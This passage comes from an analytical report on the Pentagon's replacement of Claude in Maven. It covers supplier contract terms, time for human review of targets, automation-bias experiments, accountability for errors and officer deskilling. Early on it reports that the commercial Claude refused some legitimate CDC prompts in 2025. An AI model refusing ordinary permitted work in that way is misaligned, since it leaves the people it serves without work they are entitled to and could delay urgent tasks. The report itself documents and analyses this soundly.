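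Every supplier poses the same problem. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was technically no riskier than any other such model, so its case rested on distrust of the company. Lin found nothing in the record to justify that distrust, whereas the D.C. Circuit's majority left the judgement largely to Hegseth.

A supplier can also disrupt a customer's work by accident. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, and Lin saw no sign of malice. A similar refusal could be much more serious if military staff needed a report on a suspected chemical attack summarised within minutes.

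Withholding new versions is a slower form of pressure, because an old model keeps working but gradually falls behind those that opponents use. In April Anthropic gave government agencies access to its new Mythos model. The National Security Agency had begun to deploy it, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a risk the month before.

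### What it takes to replace a model

Michael had described the Pentagon as "single-threaded on one vendor". In September he said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its competitors.

Before a replacement can run on the classified networks, its maker needs security clearances, a cloud company has to install the model on approved computers, and the Pentagon has to test it and authorise its use. Anthropic's vetting took three times the six months Trump allowed for the phase-out, so a company with none of this in place would probably have missed the deadline.

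Engineers then have to adapt the prompts and tools. An engineer who wrote a Maven function to extract names and dates from reports may have adjusted its instructions for weeks until Claude reliably produced the format that the next program expects. A new model might add a sentence of explanation that stops the next program from reading the result. That fault is easy to notice, but if the model reads 04/03 as 3 April instead of 4 March, the wrong date may go onto the map without any warning.

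Testers need to rerun the old cases to find such errors. An office with 50 functions and 200 test reports for each would have 10,000 outputs to grade, and should repeat at least part of this work whenever the supplier delivers a new version. Because Maven's users build their own functions, the office may not have a complete list of what to test.

Operators also have to learn a new model's typical errors. Suppose the old and new models each make mistakes in 1 per cent of reports, or 100 in 10,000. The old model usually gets place names wrong, so operators check the names and catch 90 of the 100 errors. The new model more often gets dates wrong, but operators keep checking names and catch only 30. The number of missed errors rises from 10 to 70, although both models would get the same score in a test.

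By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The Pentagon had originally aimed to finish by the end of August but was delayed by the number of systems that contained Claude, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

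Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, far faster than either. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the switch had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men have an interest in describing the switch as a success. Neither gave error rates, and users who immediately notice faster answers may never learn that an answer contained a mistake, such as a wrong date.

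ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). A less enthusiastic official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the portal's restrictions more than its models, because users could not build agents or connect the software to their email.

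Contractors had a further problem because some of their products contain Claude and others include work that Claude helped produce. An engineer can replace the model inside a product, but code that Claude has already written runs without it, and rewriting that code would be expensive, with little obvious gain in security. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on such cases.

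The Pentagon now wants several models available at once. This protects it if a supplier withdraws, goes bankrupt or falls behind, and lets officers choose a fast model for one job and a more careful one for another. But each model needs its own tests, so the office with 50 functions would have to grade 30,000 outputs if it used three models. If it saves money by testing only its main model, the other two may fail when it needs them.

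### The terms other companies accepted

The replacement suppliers all accepted some version of "any lawful use", but their terms differ. OpenAI published part of its contract. Press reports from April 2026 describe Google's terms. Less is public about xAI's terms; the company is now SpaceX's AI division.

| Company | General permission | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
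| Anthropic's offer | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | Prohibited if fully autonomous | Mass surveillance prohibited |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Intentional domestic surveillance prohibited |
| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | "Not intended" without appropriate human oversight | Mass surveillance "not intended" without such oversight |
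| xAI, as reported | All lawful uses | No published exception | No published exception |

OpenAI's clause on weapons is looser than Anthropic's because it depends on existing law and policy. A weapon that passed senior review under Directive 3000.09 could therefore comply with OpenAI's terms but not with Anthropic's. If the Pentagon later relaxes its policy, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 version of the directive still applies, because the contract cites it by date. No court has tested that argument. OpenAI added the clause on surveillance a few days after announcing the deal, in response to criticism.

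OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and keep cleared employees involved. Amodei dismissed these protections as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. If they do work, the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic with a supplier that has looser terms but is better able to block a request, since Anthropic could neither see the military's prompts nor alter a deployed model.

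Google's reported contract is closer to what Hegseth wanted. It gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Such adjustments could prevent refusals like those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but each one may change how the model behaves on other tasks, so the military would have to retest it.

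## What changes in the command structure

The cases differ most in how late someone can still stop a mistake. The governments' agreements on nuclear weapons apply mainly to missile warning, since they protect the decision at the end of that chain on whether to launch nuclear weapons.

| Case | Kind of coupling | Who or what acts on the output | Time for review | Last chance to stop an error | Can anyone undo the action? |
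|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven in the Iran war | Informing and proposing | Officers, then aircrews and missile units | No published figure | Human approval of the strike | No |
| Report on the Chinese ship | Informing | Officers planning the boarding | No published figure | Cancelling the operation, as officials did | Aircraft can turn back; a boarding is harder to reverse |
| Air Force planning tests | Proposing | Battle managers, in a simulation | Minutes | The choice of a plan | Yes |
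| Missile warning (planned) | Informing | Duty officers and the president | Minutes | The president's decision | Not after a launch |
| Simulated nuclear crises | Proposing, or acting within a game | The researchers' software | None | None | Yes, by restarting |
| Army network defence | Acting, under supervision | AI agents | No published figure | The agent's limits, then a human check of each task | Usually |
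| ECHOTRIBBLE (planned) | Acting | AI agents | Possibly none | Triggers and limits chosen before the start | Not always |
| Drone orchestrators (in tests) | Proposing, then acting | Drones | Seconds to minutes | Approval of the plan, or a cancellation while the radio works | Movements yes, attacks no |
| Replacing Claude in Maven | Informing and proposing | Maven's users | Months | Tests before the new model enters service | Yes, if an older model is still available |

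How directly an AI system is coupled to weapons or networks does not reliably predict how much harm its errors can do. The chatbot that misread the ship's cargo had no access to any weapon, but its text nearly led to an armed boarding. An Army agent can act directly on a network and do nothing worse than disconnect a laptop for ten minutes.

How a headquarters arranges its people around the model matters a great deal. Anthony King argues in a 2025 book, quoted by Forecast International, that writers have "fetishized AI as a technology" and ignored its effect on organisations.

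### Smaller staffs

The best-known evidence that software can replace staff officers comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven. Troops look for possible targets, identify and locate them, rule out the unlawful ones, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. The exercises begin with simple simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) claims that the corps's cell of about 20 people matched the 2003 Iraq cell, which handled urgent targets with the support of more than 2,000 people.

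Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Many of these people had helped build the system. The brief leaves out operational details because Maven was in use, so it doesn't explain what "performance" meant, how many targets each cell handled or how often it was wrong. The two staff counts also may not cover the same jobs. At least 21 companies worked on the software, in 90-day cycles of development and testing. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, they asked its developers to improve it. A full count of the people supporting the 20 would include some of those developers.

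*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the hundredfold difference in the comparison with Iraq is in the number of staff. A large reduction in staff is still plausible, because much of the old work was copying data between systems. The exercises have since moved on to other problems. *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) reports that troops at Fort Bragg used Maven in December 2025 to share data for defence against aircraft and drones.

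Small staffs save money and are harder for an enemy to find because they have fewer people, vehicles and radios. But if Maven fails, 20 people cannot take over the manual work of 2,000, and losing five officers removes a quarter of the cell.

Proposals to redesign staffs would do more than reduce headcount. Army Cyber Command has chosen to give AI agents human jobs, which makes the agents easier to judge because supervisors know what good work in each job looks like. But this also preserves divisions of labour that exist because one person can read only so much.

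In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer proposed replacing the military staff structure, whose separate sections for intelligence, operations and supply date from Napoleon's time. They compared several designs using scenarios of a Chinese campaign against Taiwan, and preferred one in which people and AI agents revise plans together in continuous loops. Such a staff could react to news much faster. However, when one section hands work to the next, a second group of people looks at it, and a continuous loop would need another place for that check.

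### How long reviewers have

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Ten reviewers on duty throughout would have 14.4 minutes per target if each target needed one reviewer, and 4.8 minutes if each needed three.

The calculation is illustrative, because nobody has published the number of reviewers and planners had prepared many of the targets before the war, when they had far more time. The pace also slowed later. At the average of 340 targets a day over the first 38 days, the same ten people would have 42 minutes per target, or 14 minutes if each target needed three reviewers.

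The calculation can also start from the time a good check takes. If three people each need 30 minutes per target, 1,000 new targets take 1,500 hours. To finish in 24 hours, a headquarters would need about 63 reviewers on duty at any moment, or about 190 across three shifts, far more than the 20 people in the Scarlet Dragon cell. If 900 of the targets had already passed a recent review, six or seven reviewers on duty would be enough. The staff saving therefore depends partly on how current the old reviews are, and the school in Minab was on a list that reviewers had approved repeatedly.

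According to Probasco, Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement may become a formality at such speeds.

The number of errors depends on the minimum confidence score a commander accepts as well as the time spent on each target. Israel has used a system called Lavender to search databases for suspected fighters in Gaza. Early reports said that its operators had only seconds to judge each result, but Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used the system to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. A commander who lowers the minimum from 90 to 80 per cent affects every later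 review. If the scores are accurate, one in five of the lowest-scoring targets admitted will be wrong, instead of one in ten.

Reviewers who approve only lawful targets could still take part in much greater destruction. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives the example of a human staff that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. In the past, armies left many lawful targets alone because they lacked the capacity to strike them all. Software removes part of that limit.

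Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor, suggest stricter rules for strikes that rely on such software. One option is to presume that a strike is unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Another is to allow civilian harm only when the target is especially valuable. Shereshevsky accepts that "valuable" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by moving its forces closer to civilians. The argument is also theoretical. It is unclear whether an army that wanted to strike every possible target would be much more restrained without the software.

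### Experiments on automation bias

More time helps only if reviewers use it to question the machine. Air defence crews have relied on automation when it was wrong and overlooked it when it was right. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recounts two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Faults in the Patriot system's automatic identification of aircraft contributed to both, and the crews' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the Vincennes overlooked a correct reading. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for a tendency to reject good advice from a machine.

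Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. In each of ten rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. A brief introduction to AI might therefore make officers more inclined to follow its advice, although the study compared different people and did not train anyone.

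In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
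| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when told testing was still under way | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but they were also much better at the task. The public got 52 per cent right in practice, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. They suggest that West Point's training helped, but the cadets also differed from the public in other ways and took the test three years later.

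The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about four rounds out of nine, which makes roughly 524 easier rounds with advice. The published count of 516 is close to that total, so it probably includes rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. In those rounds, a cadet who kept a right answer would appear to have rejected correct advice.

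The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that an adviser was well tested, whether it was a person or a program. Kahn and colleagues see this as sensible trust, but the adviser labelled well tested was no more accurate than the other, because both gave random advice. Officers who respond to such labels need somebody to check that the labels are true.

The largest of the military experiments found that participants distrusted the AI system. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, used a replica of a real targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky, one of its three researchers, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system,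 especially if many civilians might die. More detail about the evidence removed the gap. This shows that explanations can make people more willing to use AI, but a persuasive explanation does harm if the recommendation is wrong.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in Australia in which 81 trainee officers acted as gunners. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached friendly troops carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of an image recogniser. The labels made no significant difference. In one of the two sets of clips, trainees were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger had a camera, and even correct labels did not measurably reduce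 that error. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels might be wrong.

In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems for high-level decisions. The officers said they would trust a system more if its use was non-lethal, it was precise, people kept some control over it and it had international oversight. They answered without time pressure, and the reports about staff at Central Command suggest that people can behave differently in a war.

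The experiments are strong evidence that officers do not always defer to machines. But in the West Point and Australian tests, people could look at the aircraft or the stranger themselves. An officer who relies on a language model's summary has no such direct view. The report on the Chinese ship required officers to find a mistake in a long, fluent text, which none of these experiments asked them to do.

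### Training and displays that reduce over-reliance

Changes to the display have produced mixed results. A study for National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation an AI adviser gave, whichever level they chose. They said they relied on the advice more when the explanations were fuller, but their decisions did not show this. Interviews with users are therefore a poor way to measure reliance. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the best designs make people check the output for themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

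*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a study outside the armed forces, also found that paying people extra for making independent decisions significantly reduced over-reliance on AI. A headquarters that praises staff for the number of targets they process encourages over-reliance. It could instead credit reviewers for rejecting bad targets, though it would also have to discourage them from rejecting good ones to get the credit.

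Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues also found that people followed wrong advice more often when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine. A military version could add a few false targets to the review queue and record how many the reviewers catch, as long as the software removed them all before any order went out.

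Training and displays also have to fit the procedures around them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), whose cases include Army and Navy air defence, recommends combining training, design and process. Teaching officers to question Maven will achieve little if their orders give them a minute per target.

### Decisions that move up or down

A shared picture lets senior commanders intervene in small decisions and lets junior officers make larger ones. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, generals at distant headquarters could already watch live drone video of a single strike. Maven extends that view to a whole campaign. In the war with Iran, information that had once taken hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly reached them within minutes with Maven, according to Kahn and colleagues. Transportation Command's morning summaries gave its head similar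 access.

Direct access protects a commander from some of the errors introduced when each level summarises the one below. But he may see a vehicle on the map without knowing, as the local captain does, that it delivers water every morning. Time he spends on one vehicle is also time he can't spend on the rest of the campaign.

Other changes give more power to junior officers. Probasco explains that before Maven, the Army teams that coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite images. With Maven, they can look for targets themselves instead of asking a higher headquarters. The Marine Corps is giving accounts to personnel at every level. A drone orchestrator would let one lieutenant direct drones that used to require a team of pilots. If the link to headquarters fails, a lieutenant with a model on a local computer may have to decide alone.

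Software settings partly determine which way authority moves. Maven can limit the data people see and change their display according to their role or clearance. An administrator who gives captains a button to approve strikes has changed the command structure, perhaps without anyone rewriting the formal rules. Commanders should therefore treat changes to these settings like changes to written orders.

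Sharing data also lets more people object. Defense One (2023) quoted Col. Molly Solsbury, who led a military intelligence brigade, as saying that when information about a target conflicts, everybody knows where it came from and whom to ask. This is an advantage over separate spreadsheets, but it may be lost if 30 people can see a doubtful record and each assumes that somebody else has checked it.

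The evidence for both movements consists mostly of what the software allows. A better measure would be a count of strikes by the approver's rank, before and after a unit began using Maven. Maven's records could probably supply this count for recent years, but none is public.

### American and Chinese military thinking

American doctrine favours mission command, in which a senior officer sets the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it, because they know local conditions and may lose contact with their superiors. Software supports this approach when it gives subordinates better information, but a general who uses the same software to direct a platoon undermines mission command.

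China's armed forces have traditionally allowed junior officers less freedom. Commanders share authority with political commissars, and Communist Party committees make major decisions collectively. For about a decade, Chinese military newspapers have criticised the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. A leadership with these doubts might want AI to help weak officers decide, or to let headquarters decide for them. The second use fits better with the party's emphasis on control.

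Chinese officers are following the American experience closely. In 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an October 2026 article from the armed forces' newspaper, Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin describe Maven as a permanent part of American joint command and no longer an experimental tool. They expect it to connect the services' separate command systems and to take on planning, supply and electronic warfare. They also warn that jamming, camouflage and city buildings make its identifications less accurate, that secret data collected in one place is a tempting target, and that the volume of output may overload commanders and slow their decisions.

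American critics raise some of the same concerns. Overload would be most serious in a force that sends most decisions up the chain of command, so the warning may reflect Chinese worries as much as American practice. The article also credits Maven with more than American sources have established. Citing foreign media, it reports that the system assessed damage automatically in Iran and planned second strikes. If Chinese planners believe this, they may try to match a degree of automation that the United States has not reached.

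### Who answers for an error

Several people and companies can contribute to one mistake. In a hypothetical case, an analyst fails to update a record, so a clinic is still listed in the database as a barracks. Maven ranks it as a target, a language model's summary leaves out the date of the record, and a commander approves the strike.

| Contributor | Part in the error | Main route to accountability | Main obstacle |
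|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Left the record out of date | Discipline, or a court martial for neglect of duty | Many others may have handled the record |
| Software company | Ranked the clinic without a warning | Its contract with the Pentagon | The Pentagon may have approved the design |
| Model maker | Supplied the model that left out the date | A contract with the Pentagon or the software company | A contract may promise little about accuracy |
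| Commander | Approved the strike | Discipline, a court martial or a war crimes trial | An honest mistake is usually not a crime |

The law of war places the main duty on the people who plan and decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. What is feasible depends on the time and information they have. When software sets the pace, a commander with five minutes per target can argue that no further check was feasible, even though a superior chose that pace and could have chosen a slower one. Kahn and colleagues argue that leaders are at fault if they write standing procedures instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies.

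Suing the companies would be difficult. Since 1988, American law has protected military suppliers from many claims over faulty designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. The rule suits an aircraft part better than a language model, because no specification lists what a model will write. But courts have also dismissed combat-related claims against contractors. The Pentagon is in a stronger position because its contracts can require accuracy tests and the reporting of known faults.

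The state remains responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, even if no individual committed a crime. It can pay compensation and publish the findings of its investigation. These steps may matter more to the families of the dead than a trial of one analyst, though governments seldom take them quickly.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person may remain formally responsible for a decision while the system shapes it by shifting attention, confidence and responsibility. Dobos and colleagues warn of a responsibility gap, in which soldiers take less care because they can blame the machine. Deferring to software may also spare them some of the guilt of a bad outcome. Both effects are plausible, but the Australian experiment found no sign that soldiers relied on the labels.

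The public may not assign blame as the law does. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports experiments on whether Americans blame drone operators differently for civilian deaths when the machine has more autonomy. If a person at the end of the chain takes the blame for decisions that others built into the software, those others have less reason to improve it. A log of what each person and program received, changed and approved would at least let an investigator divide the responsibility fairly.

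### Learning work that software now does

Junior officers have traditionally learned to judge target files by building many of them. An analyst who builds ten a week completes about 500 in a year. If software drafts 95 per cent of them, she builds only 25 a year and would need 20 years to get the same practice. She may review thousands in that time, but reviewing a finished file teaches less about the mistakes that can occur in building one.

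Much of the lost work was not worth keeping, because collecting data probably taught analysts little about analysis. Some of it was useful, because searching for records by hand showed them which databases were out of date. An analyst with more time to compare sources could become better at the job than her predecessors, unless her unit uses the saved time to process more targets.

Moral judgement may also decline through lack of practice, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Dobos and colleagues explain that this would matter because a soldier who has always had a machine's advice may one day face a choice on which the machine has none. Tucker, in *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, worries more about officers losing the ability to tell fact from fiction, which they need to supervise the tools at all.

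Some remedies are simple. Delaporte (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, calls for building "cognitive resilience" into training. A unit could have each new analyst complete 50 files by hand before using the software. Instructors could also give trainees a polished report with one false claim and grade them on whether they find it. After that, the unit could switch the software off for one day a month, about a twentieth of its working days, which would be easier to accept in peacetime than during a war.

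An afternoon's experiment cannot measure a loss of skill over a career. The colonels who review Maven's recommendations in 2026 learned to select targets before it existed. Lieutenants who join this year will reach that rank in the late 2040s, and many of them may never have built a target list without Maven.
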